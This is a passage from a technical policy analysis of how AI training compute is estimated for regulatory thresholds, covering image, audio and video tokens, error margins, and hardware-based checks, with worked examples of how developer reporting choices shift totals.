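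Casper and colleagues exempt free open resources, so a startup that downloaded SigLIP 2 could leave the encoder's pretraining out of its reported training compute. Google might not be able to do the same for a Gemma model if Google had released the encoder shortly before.

The evidence is mixed on how much capability the pretraining adds. Ge and colleagues replaced the pretrained encoder with an identical one that started from random parameters, and over 8 billion tokens of training the random encoder gave no advantage in reading text in images. That suggests that most of the encoder's benefit comes from pretraining. But Brown and colleagues trained for much longer, between 56 billion and 1.1 trillion token-equivalents, and found that an encoder that started from random parameters did as well as a pretrained one at equal lifetime compute. Using 60% of the compute budget to pretrain the encoder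 made the final model worse. Even when they didn't count the pretraining compute, more pretraining didn't improve answers to questions about images.

The most likely explanation is that pretraining saves time early on, but a long enough joint run catches up. A developer that pretrains its encoder separately may therefore end up with a higher lifetime total than one that trains everything together, without having a better model. It would still be odd to leave the pretraining out, even if thresholds are meant to track capability, because the finished model contains its results and the other developer has to count the same kind of work when it happens inside the main run.

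### Models without an encoder

Some recent models have no encoder, which makes their compute easier to estimate. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 converts each square of 48 × 48 pixels to a backbone token with a single matrix of 35 million parameters. An image of 960 × 960 pixels would give 400 tokens. Nearly all the compute on images happens in the backbone, so 6PD with backbone tokens misses only about 0.3% of it.

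*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes a second large model of this kind, Inkling, from the company Thinking Machines Lab. Inkling first passes squares of 40 × 40 pixels through a small four-layer network. Later versions of an encoder-free model may not be encoder-free, though. Brown and colleagues report that Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, has an encoder with 292 million parameters.

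Leaving out encoders would make comparisons between models with and without them unfair. Brown and colleagues found that a model without an encoder needed about three times as much compute as a model with one to answer questions about images equally well. If the developer of the model with an encoder left the encoder's compute out of the total, the gap would look wider than it is.

A third design puts parameters that only image tokens use inside the backbone, so 6PD can overstate the compute. In one of Brown and colleagues' models, the backbone has 1.7 billion shared parameters and 0.4 billion for images only. Text tokens make up 76% of the total and do not use the image-only parameters, so counting all 2.1 billion parameters for every token would overstate the compute by about 17%. As with mixture-of-experts models, the solution is to count only the parameters that each token uses.

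### Images as codes and text as pictures

Another way to feed images to a language model is to turn them into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, as is done with text. A discrete image tokenizer is a separate network that replaces each small area of an image with the number of the nearest entry in a list. If it produces one number for every 16 × 16 pixels, a 512 × 512 image becomes 1,024 numbers. The language model can process these like text tokens and can also learn to predict them, which lets it generate images.

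These tokens are hard to overlook, because they sit in the training data alongside the text. But a developer might leave out the image tokenizer's compute. A text tokenizer is a simple program that takes almost no compute, while an image tokenizer has to be trained and then run on every image. Since the codes for an image don't change, a developer would normally calculate them once and store them. Deciding whether to count the tokenizer's forward passes is therefore like deciding whether to count a frozen encoder's, and deciding whether to count its training is like deciding whether to count an encoder's pretraining. The case for leaving the tokenizer out is a little stronger if the finished model only writes text, because users may then never need the part that turns codes back into pictures.

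Text can also be given to a model as an image. For models that read text this way, Ziegler and colleagues drew each sentence as a picture and cut it into patches 32 pixels wide. An average English sentence came to 42 tokens, 129 bytes or 29 patches, and its Chinese translation came to 71 tokens, 120 bytes or 21 patches.

The same Chinese sentence takes 70% fewer positions as a picture than as text tokens. For a model of a given size, this actually reduces compute, as merging does, because fewer positions pass through the model. Ziegler and colleagues' models convert patches with a single projection, so an estimate based on backbone tokens leaves out no encoder compute. If a developer used a large encoder to read the text instead, the encoder's compute would offset part of the saving, and the same kind of estimate would overstate the saving.

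These figures also show why a token threshold would be a poor substitute for a compute threshold. A developer could cut its token count for Chinese text by more than two-thirds by rendering the same text as images.

### An image model measured without tokens

The European Commission avoids all these choices in its only example of an image model. Model B is a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters, meaning that it learns to produce images by removing noise from them. The Commission estimates its compute from the time its chips ran. The model's documentation gives 200,000 hours on A100 chips. The Commission assumes that each chip could perform at most 3 × 10^14 operations per second and achieved half of that:

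200,000 × 3,600 seconds × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10^23. For 6PD to give the unrounded figure, the model would have needed 18 trillion tokens, but there may be no sensible way to count them. Many image generators use convolutions, which apply the same small set of parameters repeatedly across the picture. As Erben and colleagues explain, the compute for such a network depends heavily on image size, not just on the number of parameters. The guidelines offer 6PD only for some dense language models, so the Commission's choice is consistent with its own rules.

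The guidelines' more general formula, based on full passes, fits models with encoders better than 6PD does, because a full pass includes the encoder as well as the backbone. But a full pass also includes a backward pass, which a frozen encoder doesn't have, so the developer still has to count that encoder's operations separately.

Calculating compute from chip time avoids the need to define an image token, but requires an assumption about utilisation. Model B is above the 10^23 FLOP criterion at the Commission's assumed utilisation of 50%, but would fall below it at anything under about 46%.

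## How audio and video inputs are turned into tokens and counted

Unlike photographs, audio and video have a duration, so developers have to choose how many tokens to make from each second. Published systems vary widely in this rate. Some also produce several tokens for the same moment, and not all of those tokens pass through the main network.

### Sound through an encoder

Many models take in sound much as they take in images. The software turns a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment. An encoder processes the chart's columns, called frames, and its outputs go to the backbone along with the text.

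Suppose the software makes 100 frames per second, the encoder's first layer combines them in pairs, and the developer then merges the encoder's outputs in pairs. One second of sound becomes 100 frames, then 50 encoder positions, then 25 backbone tokens. The backbone's compute depends on the 25 tokens, and nearly all of the encoder's compute depends on the 50 positions. If the encoder has 0.6 billion parameters and the backbone has 7 billion, the encoder adds 17% to the backbone's compute on sound, by the same formula as for images.

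Short recordings can also need padding. If an encoder accepts only 30-second windows, a 5-second clip needs 25 seconds of padding, which the encoder processes like real sound.

Google's *Media resolution*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, gives a rate of 25 tokens per second for audio, or 90,000 tokens per hour. Because the rate is fixed, an hour of near-silence takes up as many tokens as an hour of fast speech.

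### Several codes for one moment

A neural audio codec is a network that compresses sound into a series of numbers and can turn them back into sound. As with image codes, a language model can learn to predict these numbers, which lets it speak as well as listen.

*Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of this kind from the research laboratory Kyutai. Its codec, Mimi, divides audio into 12.5 steps per second, each covering 80 milliseconds, and produces eight codes for every step. Each code is the number of an entry in a list of 2,048. The first code mainly captures what the speaker is saying, and the other seven add detail about how it sounds.

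Moshi represents one second of audio as 12.5 steps of eight codes each, or 100 codes. Its main network, which has 7 billion parameters, runs once per step. It looks up a list of numbers for each of the eight codes and adds the lists together, so a single input represents all eight. Counting 12.5 tokens per second therefore matches the number of passes through this network, while counting 100 does not.

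A much smaller network, the Depth Transformer, then predicts the eight codes one after another. It has six layers and a width of 1,024, so each code passes through roughly 0.1 billion parameters. The full network is larger because it has separate parameters for each of the eight codes, but as in a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for a given code count toward the compute for that code.

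| What one counts | Tokens per second | Compute for one second of sound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the main network only | 12.5 | 5.3 × 10^11 |
| Steps in the main network and codes in the small one | 12.5 and 100 | 5.9 × 10^11 |
| Every code, as if it went through the main network | 100 | 4.2 × 10^12 |

The middle row is correct. The small network adds about 11% to the main network's compute on sound. Calculating 6PD with 100 tokens per second and the main network's parameters as P gives about seven times the true figure.

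Later in training, Moshi learns to follow two voices at once, its own and the user's. Each step then has 16 codes, and the small network adds about 23% instead of 11%. The main network still runs 12.5 times per second.

Moshi also predicts the text of its own speech, one token per step. Défossez and colleagues put English speech at three to four text tokens per second, so about 65% of the text stream is padding for steps without text. The padding adds no passes through the main network, which has to run at every step for the audio anyway.

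Each step has 17 entries when the text stream is included. An hour of conversation can be counted as 45,000 steps or 765,000 entries, while its transcript might have only 11,000 to 14,000 text tokens.

*Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026) describes a Hindi version of Moshi with a new text tokenizer. An hour of Hindi still takes 45,000 steps, the same as an hour of English, because the codec, Mimi, determines the number of steps per second. The developers kept Mimi frozen and trained only the other two networks.

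### From hours of sound to compute

Hours of audio are enough for a compute estimate if the developer also gives the step rate, the size of the networks and how many hours the model processed. Défossez and colleagues give the amount of audio in each batch and the number of batches, which makes the calculation possible:

| Stage | Audio processed (hours) | Steps on audio | Text-only tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
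| Text model (Helium) | None | None | 2.1 trillion |
| Audio pretraining | 8 million | 360 billion | 600 billion |
| Training on separated voices | 720,000 | 32 billion | 12 billion |
| Telephone conversations | 6,700 | 0.3 billion | None |
| Instruction tuning | 81,000 | 3.6 billion | None |

Moshi's main network started from the language model Helium. The table assumes that text-only batches made up half the steps in audio pretraining and a tenth in the next stage, which is the most natural reading of the paper.

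The main network processed about 3.1 trillion positions, so 6PD gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The small network adds less than 2%. Counting every audio code as a token in the main network would double the total to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. This error is smaller than for a single second of sound because most of the training was on text.

By this estimate, Moshi exceeds the EU's criterion of 10^23 FLOP only when Helium's training is included. The later stages alone took 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Excluding Helium would be hard to defend, because its parameters became Moshi's main network and were then trained further.

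The table counts every hour of audio processed, including repeats, so its figures are larger than the datasets. Pretraining made slightly more than one pass over 7 million hours of audio. Instruction tuning made about four passes over a little more than 20,000 hours of synthetic speech. An estimate based on dataset sizes would miss roughly three-quarters of the instruction-tuning audio, but that stage is so short that the total would barely change.

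The estimate leaves out two other sources of compute. The developers saved memory by recalculating activations, so their chips performed up to a third more operations than the formula gives. They also trained Mimi for 4 million steps with 128 twelve-second excerpts in each batch, or about 1.7 million hours of sound. Training Mimi's transformer layers took less than 5 × 10^19 FLOP. The additional compute for its convolutional layers is harder to calculate because they apply the same parameters many times per second, but it is unlikely to change the total for Moshi much.

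Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues list 1,016 H100 chips in *moshika pytorch bf16*, a page that accompanies the released model. A second estimate of compute, based on this hardware, would also require the length of time the chips ran.

### How many tokens are in an hour of video

Models usually process only a sample of a video's frames. Google samples one frame per second for Gemini in its standard mode, while ordinary video has 24 or more frames per second. Each sampled frame becomes a fixed number of tokens. For Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, Google lists 70 tokens per frame by default and 280 at high resolution.

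An hour at one frame per second has 3,600 frames, so it comes to 252,000 tokens at the default setting and about 1 million at the high one. Changing the sampling rate has just as direct an effect:

| Frames per second | Tokens per frame | Tokens for one hour, without sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 126,000 |
| 1 | 70 | 252,000 |
| 1 | 280 | 1,008,000 |
| 2 | 280 | 2,016,000 |

For the same film, the last count is 16 times the first. The soundtrack adds 90,000 tokens in every row, a large share of the total at the default setting but a small one at high resolution.

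Reported token counts roughly match the published rates. GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash*, a test on television news, reports 191,478 tokens for a 30-minute broadcast at low resolution and 559,560 at high. The published rates for frames and sound would give 171,000 and 549,000. Timestamps may explain part of the difference, since Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*, an older price list, labels the audio rate of 25 tokens per second "without timestamp".

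The same price list gives 258 tokens per second for video. Google's guide to counting tokens still gives a fixed rate of 263 tokens per second, alongside newer figures of about 100 or 300 per second including sound. The fixed rate probably dates from earlier models. At that rate, an hour of video would be 947,000 tokens, almost four times the current default.

Gemini also has an "agentic" mode, in which the model loads only the parts of a video that it needs to answer a question. Google estimates that this could reduce an hour-long lecture from about 1.08 million tokens to 108,000. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* points out that developers who already sample fewer frames would save less. If a developer trained a model in this mode, the token count would depend on the questions as well as the videos.

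These settings apply when people use Gemini. They don't show how Google sampled video in training, so they can't be used to estimate training compute from hours of video.

### Skipping frames and merging them

Skipping a frame and merging it with its neighbour both reduce the number of backbone tokens. A skipped frame never enters any network, so leaving it out of the count omits no computation, but a merged frame may already have gone through the encoder.

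Suppose a model samples one video frame per second and each frame has 1,120 patches. An encoder with 0.4 billion parameters processes the patches, and the software merges every four outputs into one token, leaving 280 tokens per frame. The backbone, which has 27 billion parameters, then receives about 1 million tokens per hour of video. If the developer also merges each pair of frames into 280 tokens, the backbone receives 504,000.

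If this merging happens after the encoder, the encoder processes all 4 million patches in the hour of video. By the omitted-share formula, its compute is 12% of the backbone's compute on video. If the developer instead cuts the video into patches that each cover two frames before the encoder, the encoder processes half as many patches and its share is 6%. The backbone receives the same number of tokens either way, so readers can't tell from the token count alone which method the developer used.

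### The same gameplay as 906 billion tokens or 1.63 billion

In one published case, the choice of network in front of the transformer changes the token count by a factor of 556. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, trained transformers on recordings of people playing the video game *Bleeding Edge*. Their dataset has 1.63 billion observation-action pairs, each made up of one game frame and the player's controller input.

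In one version, a frozen network turns each frame into 540 codes and the controller input adds 16 more, for 556 tokens per frame-and-controller pair and 906 billion across the dataset. In the other version, a small convolutional network condenses each frame into a single input, so the same dataset has only 1.63 billion tokens. Pearce and colleagues define D as the number of inputs the transformer receives and calculate compute as 6PD in both cases.

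For a transformer with 50 million parameters, one pass over the data takes 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP in the first version and 4.9 × 10^17 in the second, because the first version processes 556 times as many positions. Pearce and colleagues argue that this extra computation lets a model of the same size learn a more complex way of choosing actions. The lower token count therefore reflects a different model, not just a different way of counting.

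But the formula misses much of the convolutional network's compute. Pearce and colleagues include the network's 0.6 million parameters in P, which counts each parameter once per frame, while a convolution applies the same parameters at many places in the frame. If the network applied its average parameter at only 83 places in a 128 × 128 pixel frame, it would need as much compute as the 50-million-parameter transformer, and the true total would be twice the estimate.

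In the version with 556 tokens, P excludes the entire frozen network, which has 150 million parameters, including those that turn codes back into pictures. If all of these parameters were used at each of the 540 positions in a frame, encoding would add 24% to the training compute of a 200-million-parameter transformer. This is an upper limit. The developer can also store the codes after the first pass. For the smallest transformer trained on these 540-code frames, which has 2 million parameters, encoding could take up to 24 times the training compute that the formula counts.

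Leaving out the frozen network suits the study's purpose, which was to find the best balance between the transformer's size and the amount of data.

The study also includes an example of loss-masked tokens. Pearce and colleagues used the 556-token version to train one set of models to predict the next frame, with a loss on the 540 image tokens, and another set to predict the player's actions, with a loss on only 16 tokens. A pass over the data takes the same compute for both tasks, but counting only predicted tokens would make the first look about 34 times as large as the second.

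Some of the totals can be checked from the available details. The largest model had 894 million parameters and used 272 tokens per pair, with a smaller dataset of 97 billion tokens. Pearce and colleagues evaluated it at about 1.58 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing that by six times the parameter count gives 295 billion processed tokens, or about three passes over the data.

The paper gives the full dataset's length, frame rate and number of frames, but the three figures don't agree. About 8.6 years of play at ten frames per second should make 2.7 billion frames, not 1.63 billion. The smaller dataset's figures, 1.12 years and 355.5 million frames, do match that rate. If the 8.6 years is right, one pass over the full dataset would be about 1.5 trillion tokens instead of 906 billion.

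### Video generators

Models that generate video usually work on a compressed version of each clip. A separate network first reduces the clip in height, width and time. The generator, often a diffusion transformer, then cuts the compressed clip into space-time patches. Each patch covers a small area over a short period and is one token.

A hypothetical five-second clip with 16 frames per second and 512 × 512 pixels per frame has 80 frames and about 21 million pixels. If the compressing network reduces time by a factor of four and height and width by a factor of eight each, 20 slices of 64 × 64 positions remain, or 81,920 positions. Grouping these into patches of 2 × 2 positions gives the 20,480 tokens that the generator processes.

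Each time a clip is used in training, the software adds a random amount of noise, and the generator learns to remove it. That takes one forward and one backward pass over all 20,480 tokens. The noise is new each time, and all the clip's tokens count again towards D. If a generator with 10 billion parameters trains on 10 million such clips ten times each, it processes about 2 trillion tokens, and 6PD gives 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the EU criterion. Counting each clip only once would give a tenth of that.

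Training needs only one pass each time the model is shown a clip. The finished model may take dozens of passes to remove the noise when it generates a clip, but those passes don't count toward training compute.

The 6PD formula is less accurate for video than for most text, because one clip can be a very long sequence. By the textbook rule from the first section, attention, which compares the tokens with one another, increases the compute of a generator with a width of 5,120 by about half when a clip has 20,480 tokens. This raises the total in the example to about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the clips were twice as long, attention would add about as much compute as everything else. Two developers who processed the same number of tokens could therefore have used quite different amounts of compute, depending on the length of their clips.

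These figures all exclude the compressing network's compute. Developers normally freeze this network and can store its outputs for later epochs, but if they crop the clips differently each time, they have to run it again. The network is usually convolutional, so its compute depends on the number of pixels and frames, and multiplying its parameters by the generator's 20,480 tokens would greatly underestimate it.

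The arguments about frozen image encoders apply here too, but the case for counting the compressing network is stronger because the finished model needs it to produce usable output. The generator produces compressed video, which the network's decoder then turns into video people can watch.

Recalculating a video generator's compute requires the resolution, frame rate, compression factors, patch size and number of times the model saw each clip, as well as the number of clips or hours. Developers who train first at low resolution and later at high resolution would have to give these figures for each stage. In the EU's model documentation form, a developer could give the data size as just "10 million hours". At one frame per second, that could mean 2.5 trillion tokens at Gemini's default setting or 10 trillion at its high setting.

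## Whether error margins and hardware records make the definition unimportant

Every training compute figure is an estimate, and regulators and researchers allow for some error. If that allowance is larger than the differences between token definitions, it hardly matters which definition a developer uses. The definition would also matter less if checking records of chip use would reveal any figure that was much too low.

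### Wide margins and distant thresholds

The European Commission allows an error margin of 30%, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that add up to less than 5%. Erben and colleagues propose letting a developer leave operations out of its detailed accounts if together they make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. Researchers who compare models often tolerate larger errors. Epoch AI grades an estimate as "confident" if it is probably within a factor of three of the true value.

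The thresholds are also far apart. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is a hundred times its criterion for a general-purpose model, and the American threshold is ten times the systemic-risk threshold. Erben and colleagues argue that, on this scale, it matters little if an estimate puts a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 4 × 10^25.

For many models, the definition is unimportant. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the systemic-risk threshold unless the developer leaves out at least four-fifths of the compute. At the growth rate Heim and Koessler assume, a 30% error is equivalent to little more than two months of growth. But near a threshold, a much smaller omission can determine which rules apply, and some possible omissions are large.

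### What a 30% margin can absorb

The Commission sets the margin at 30% of the *reported* estimate, so the true figure can be between 0.7 and 1.3 times the reported one. A developer can therefore report as little as 77% of the true figure (1/1.3) or as much as 143% (1/0.7).

| What the developer leaves out | Most that the margin can absorb | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes | D/U of 1.3 | Two full epochs: 2.0. Yang and colleagues' synthetic-data run: 2.4 |
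| Padding | 23% of positions | Packed pretraining: usually below 5%. BERT with long sequences: 50% |
| Image tokens | 23% of backbone tokens | Brown and colleagues' experiments: 24% |
| A trained encoder | An addition of 30% to the backbone's compute | 27-billion-parameter backbone: 5.7%. 4-billion-parameter backbone: 38% |

Repeated passes over the full dataset soon exceed the limit. A developer who repeats only part of the data can stay within it, but only if the repetition is limited. For example, if the model sees one subset four times and everything else once, that subset can supply at most 31% of the processed tokens.

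Padding can fill up to 23% of positions without exceeding the error margin if it should count and the developer leaves it out, or up to 30% if it should not count and the developer includes it. Below 23%, the estimate therefore stays within the margin under either reading of the Commission's annex, provided that the rest of the estimate is accurate.

The Forum's 5% is much stricter and covers repeats only if D is no more than about 1.05 times U.

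### Whether the margin covers a choice

These limits assume that a developer may use the margin to cover something it has deliberately left out. The Commission's wording partly supports this, since it allows any method of estimation as long as the result is accurate enough. Deliberate approximations are also normal, and the 6PD formula is one of them.

The Commission allows the margin because precise figures can be hard to get, but a developer that knows it made four passes over its data doesn't have that difficulty. The developer must also use its best judgement, and a total is hardly its best estimate if it knows of a large omission that it could easily correct.

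Measurement errors can go in either direction, so a regulator that collects many estimates can expect some of the errors to cancel out. But a narrow definition always lowers the figure, and developers near a threshold have the most reason to choose one.

The 30% margin covers all errors together, so a deliberate omission leaves less of it for real uncertainty. A developer that leaves out 14% of its operations has room for only about another 10% of error in the same direction. It may already need the whole margin to cover uncertainty about its utilisation or its plans for the rest of the run.

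The better reading is that the definition determines what to count, and the margin applies to how accurately the developer measures it. The margin also doesn't change the threshold in the AI Act. A developer that knows its model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has crossed the 10^25 threshold, even though an honest earlier estimate could have been lower.

### One run with four totals

A hypothetical training run shows how the omissions combine. A dense model with 100 billion parameters processes 17.5 trillion positions, made up of 15 trillion text tokens, 1.7 trillion image tokens and 0.8 trillion padding tokens. The text contains 12 trillion unique tokens, of which the model sees 11 trillion once and 1 trillion four times.

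| What the developer counts | Number (trillions) | Compute by 6PD (FLOP) | Share of the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 17.5 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 100% |
| Everything except padding | 16.7 | 1.00 × 10^25 | 95% |
| Processed text tokens only | 15.0 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 86% |
| Unique text tokens only | 12.0 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 69% |

Without padding, the unrounded total is 1.002 × 10^25 FLOP, still 0.2% above the systemic-risk threshold. In practice, nobody could be sure which side such a run was on, because attention alone could add more than 0.2%.

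Leaving out the image tokens as well puts the model clearly below the threshold, but the figure is still within 30% of the largest total. If the error margin also covers the choice of definition, this developer avoids the presumption of systemic risk by not counting images that the model learned from and that an honest count would include.

The count of unique text tokens is too low even for the 30% margin. It omits padding, which raises the total by a factor of 1.05, image tokens, which raise it by 1.11, and repeats, which raise it by 1.25. Each factor is below the limit of 1.3, but their product is 1.46, so a regulator that checked each omission separately could approve all three.

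The other allowances give different results for the same run. Padding makes up 4.6% of the positions, so the Forum's 5% would cover padding but not the image tokens. Together they make up 14%, which is below the 20% cut-off that Erben and colleagues propose. Their wording covers any operations, though they probably had minor training techniques in mind rather than a whole type of input. If a regulator adopted this cut-off and then applied a 30% margin to the rest, a developer could report as little as 62% of the true figure. A run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP could then appear below the threshold.

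### Estimating compute from chip hours

The hardware-based approach starts from the chips instead of the tokens:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform in ideal conditions, and utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves. If the number of chips changes during training, the Commission has developers apply the formula to each period separately and add the results. If the chips differ in type, developers use a weighted average of the peak speeds.

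The Commission applies the formula to Model H, a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, this gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP without using a token count.

The same formula, rearranged, gives the hardware time for the invented model. At 50% utilisation, 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.9 million H100 hours, or 15 days on 16,384 chips, the number that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

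Suppose the developer discloses the hours truthfully but reports only 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator could divide this figure by the chips' combined peak output, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and get a utilisation of 34%. That would not look suspicious, because Erben and colleagues put normal utilisation for language models at 20–60%, and Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large runs. At 20–60% utilisation, the 5.9 million hours could correspond to anything from 4.2 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP.

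Chip hours are more useful for detecting very large omissions. If the true utilisation is 50%, a developer has to leave out more than 60% of the operations before the implied utilisation falls below 20%. Chip hours can also show that a small model is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because reaching it with 16-bit numbers takes 2.8 million H100 hours even at full speed.

This calculation requires the right number format. H100 chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Using that speed would halve the 2.8 million hours and make a reported total of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP look like 17% utilisation instead of 34%. When it is unclear how much work the chips did in each format, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, which may overestimate compute.

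### When utilisation comes from the token count

The hardware-based approach looks like an independent check on the token count, but often it isn't one. Developers usually calculate what they call model FLOP utilisation. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, define it as:

utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token / peak speed

For a whole run, tokens per second is D divided by the training time, and operations per token is about 6P. Putting these into the hardware formula gives:

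compute = time × peak speed × (D / time) × 6P / peak speed = 6PD

Here peak speed means the combined peak speed of all the chips. The time and the peak speed cancel out, leaving only the architecture-based estimate. In the example, a developer that counted 12 trillion tokens would calculate a utilisation of 34%. Both methods would then give 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too low.

Hardware utilisation figures also depend on how padding is treated. Enskat and Wiesner padded or cut a fixed prompt to a set length and counted the operations with a profiling program, so their utilisation figures apparently include padding. Training software that logged only real tokens would give a lower figure for the same chip activity.

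Erben and colleagues describe hardware-based estimates as a natural ceiling because they typically include all computation, whatever its purpose. That is true only if utilisation is measured on the chips. The paper also defines utilisation by tokens processed per second, and an estimate calculated that way includes only the tokens the developer chose to count.

### Measurements that don't depend on tokens

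Monitoring software for AI chips commonly reports "GPU utilisation", the share of time in which the chip is running any program. This figure doesn't depend on token counts, but it also doesn't measure how much computation the chip does. A chip that is mostly waiting for data from memory can have a high score. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, GPU utilisation was already 40–55% on NVIDIA chips with one sequence per batch, when model FLOP utilisation was about 1%. On an AMD chip, it was 100% at every batch size.

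The Commission's formula uses the average percentage of "GPU utilisation" but doesn't define the term. A developer that used a 90% reading from its monitoring software would get 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP for the invented run, almost twice the correct figure.

A better measurement uses the parts of the chip that multiply matrices, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. They perform nearly all the arithmetic in training. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe how NVIDIA combines two readings from the chip:

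utilisation = share of clock cycles with active tensor cores × clock speed / maximum clock speed

If the tensor cores are active in 60% of cycles and the chip runs at 90% of its maximum clock speed, utilisation is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. This calculation doesn't require the number of tokens or parameters.

Pedersen and colleagues tested this on matrix multiplications of known size. The chip divides matrices into tiles of fixed size and fills incomplete tiles with zeros, which is one source of overhead. After they corrected for it, the result was within 2 percentage points of the utilisation calculated from the matrix sizes. This overhead averaged 2–3% for large matrices with convenient dimensions and about 5% for other large matrices. Token counts never include this other kind of padding, but Casper and colleagues' principle of counting what the hardware does would include it.

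The chip readings also exposed software errors. For one training job on 288 chips, the software reported a utilisation of 54.27%, while the chip readings gave 25.58%. The software used a formula that didn't fit the model's design. A developer that put the software's figure into the hardware formula would have reported more than twice the compute the chips performed.

Across 608 real training jobs, the two kinds of utilisation had a correlation of 0.78, so they often differed more than they did in the controlled tests. This is partly because the chip readings include operations that model FLOP utilisation leaves out. The clock reading is also a momentary sample, so it can be wrong for any one interval, but averaging over a long run reduces this error.

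In the invented run, chip readings of about 50% would contradict a claim of 34%. The developer could innocently explain the gap by saying that it recomputed all activations, which would add a third to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and give 9.6 × 10^24. Another 5% for incomplete tiles would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25, close to the 1.05 × 10^25 that the chips performed. The explanation would be false, because the developer had recomputed nothing and had left out repeats and images.

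Recomputation is a known problem for outsiders who check compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP but the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. A regulator can detect such a gap from chip readings, but has to look at the training code or its settings to find the cause.

Power use is another possible check. Enskat and Wiesner measured six types of chip and found that power rises roughly linearly with model FLOP utilisation when arithmetic is the bottleneck. One line per chip type predicted power with an average error of about 10%, and separate lines for each number format and batch size reduced this to about 1%. On an A100 chip, each percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 watts, so raising utilisation from 34% to 50% would add roughly 70 watts.

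A regulator would have to use this relationship in reverse, inferring utilisation from power, which Enskat and Wiesner didn't test. They also used single chips and models with at most a few billion parameters. When memory was the bottleneck, power stayed fairly high while utilisation fell to about 1%. A power reading alone could therefore suggest far more computation than took place, and it would also include the electricity used for padding and recomputation.

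### Reporting both estimates

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both an architecture-based and a hardware-based estimate. For 23 models in Epoch AI's database, they found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A difference of about a factor of two would therefore not be unusual.

In the invented run, the correct hardware-based estimate is 1.46 times the count of unique text tokens. That is almost exactly the average difference in the study, so a regulator would have no particular reason to investigate. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference as evidence of non-compliance only if it were implausibly large, such as a factor of more than ten. By that standard, a developer could leave out most of its repeats in most runs without prompting an investigation.

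The proposal also involves averaging the two estimates. The study's main text uses the geometric mean, the square root of their product, while its annex uses the harmonic mean. For estimates of 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 8.7 × 10^24 and the harmonic mean is 8.5 × 10^24. Both means are below the threshold, although the hardware-based estimate is above it.

Averaging two estimates makes sense when both are uncertain attempts to measure the same quantity, because their errors may partly cancel out. It makes less sense when they measure different quantities, such as all the training operations and only the operations on unique text, because the mean doesn't correspond to anything that happened in training. It would be better to find out why the figures differ and correct whichever one is wrong.

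Requiring both estimates is still useful because it catches large arithmetic errors and makes a developer disclose its chip hours and utilisation, which a regulator can investigate. A cloud company that rented out the chips could confirm the hours, though this is less reassuring if the two companies belong to the same group.

Developers can also misreport hours. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that owns its data centre and claims to use 80% of its computing power to run finished models, when the whole site is training a new one. The paper suggests building chips that log their own operations. Such logs would make it harder to lie about the total, but they wouldn't show how much of it was padding or recomputation.

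### Records that would settle the count

Most disagreements about token definitions don't require new chips. A few ordinary training records would let a regulator calculate every total in the example:

| Record | What it gives | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps, batch size and sequence length | All positions | 875,000 steps × 2,500 sequences × 8,000 positions = 17.5 trillion |
| Padding share | Positions without real tokens | 4.6%, or 0.8 trillion |
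| Size and number of epochs of each text source | Unique and processed text tokens | 11 trillion once and 1 trillion four times: 12 trillion unique, 15 trillion processed |
| Encoder inputs and merging factor | Image tokens and the encoder's compute | 6.8 trillion patches, merged in fours: 1.7 trillion backbone tokens |

If batch size or sequence length changed during training, the developer would have to give these figures for each stage. The padding, text tokens and image tokens should also add up to the number of positions, as they do here. A mismatch may mean that the developer left out a source or an extra pass.

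Only the encoder's compute requires further details, namely its size and whether the developer froze it. In this example, training a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder would add 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.2% of the total, so a regulator could ignore it. The regulator would also need to know whether the software removed padding before the calculation and whether it recomputed activations.

Researchers already reconstruct compute from records like these. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which compares models trained on brain scans, estimates compute by multiplying the operations for one training example by the batch size and the number of steps, rather than using the parameter count alone. When a release gives only the number of examples and epochs, the study uses the batch size to calculate the number of steps. For one small model, 1.0037 × 10^12 operations per example and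 832,000 processed examples give 8.35 × 10^17 FLOP.

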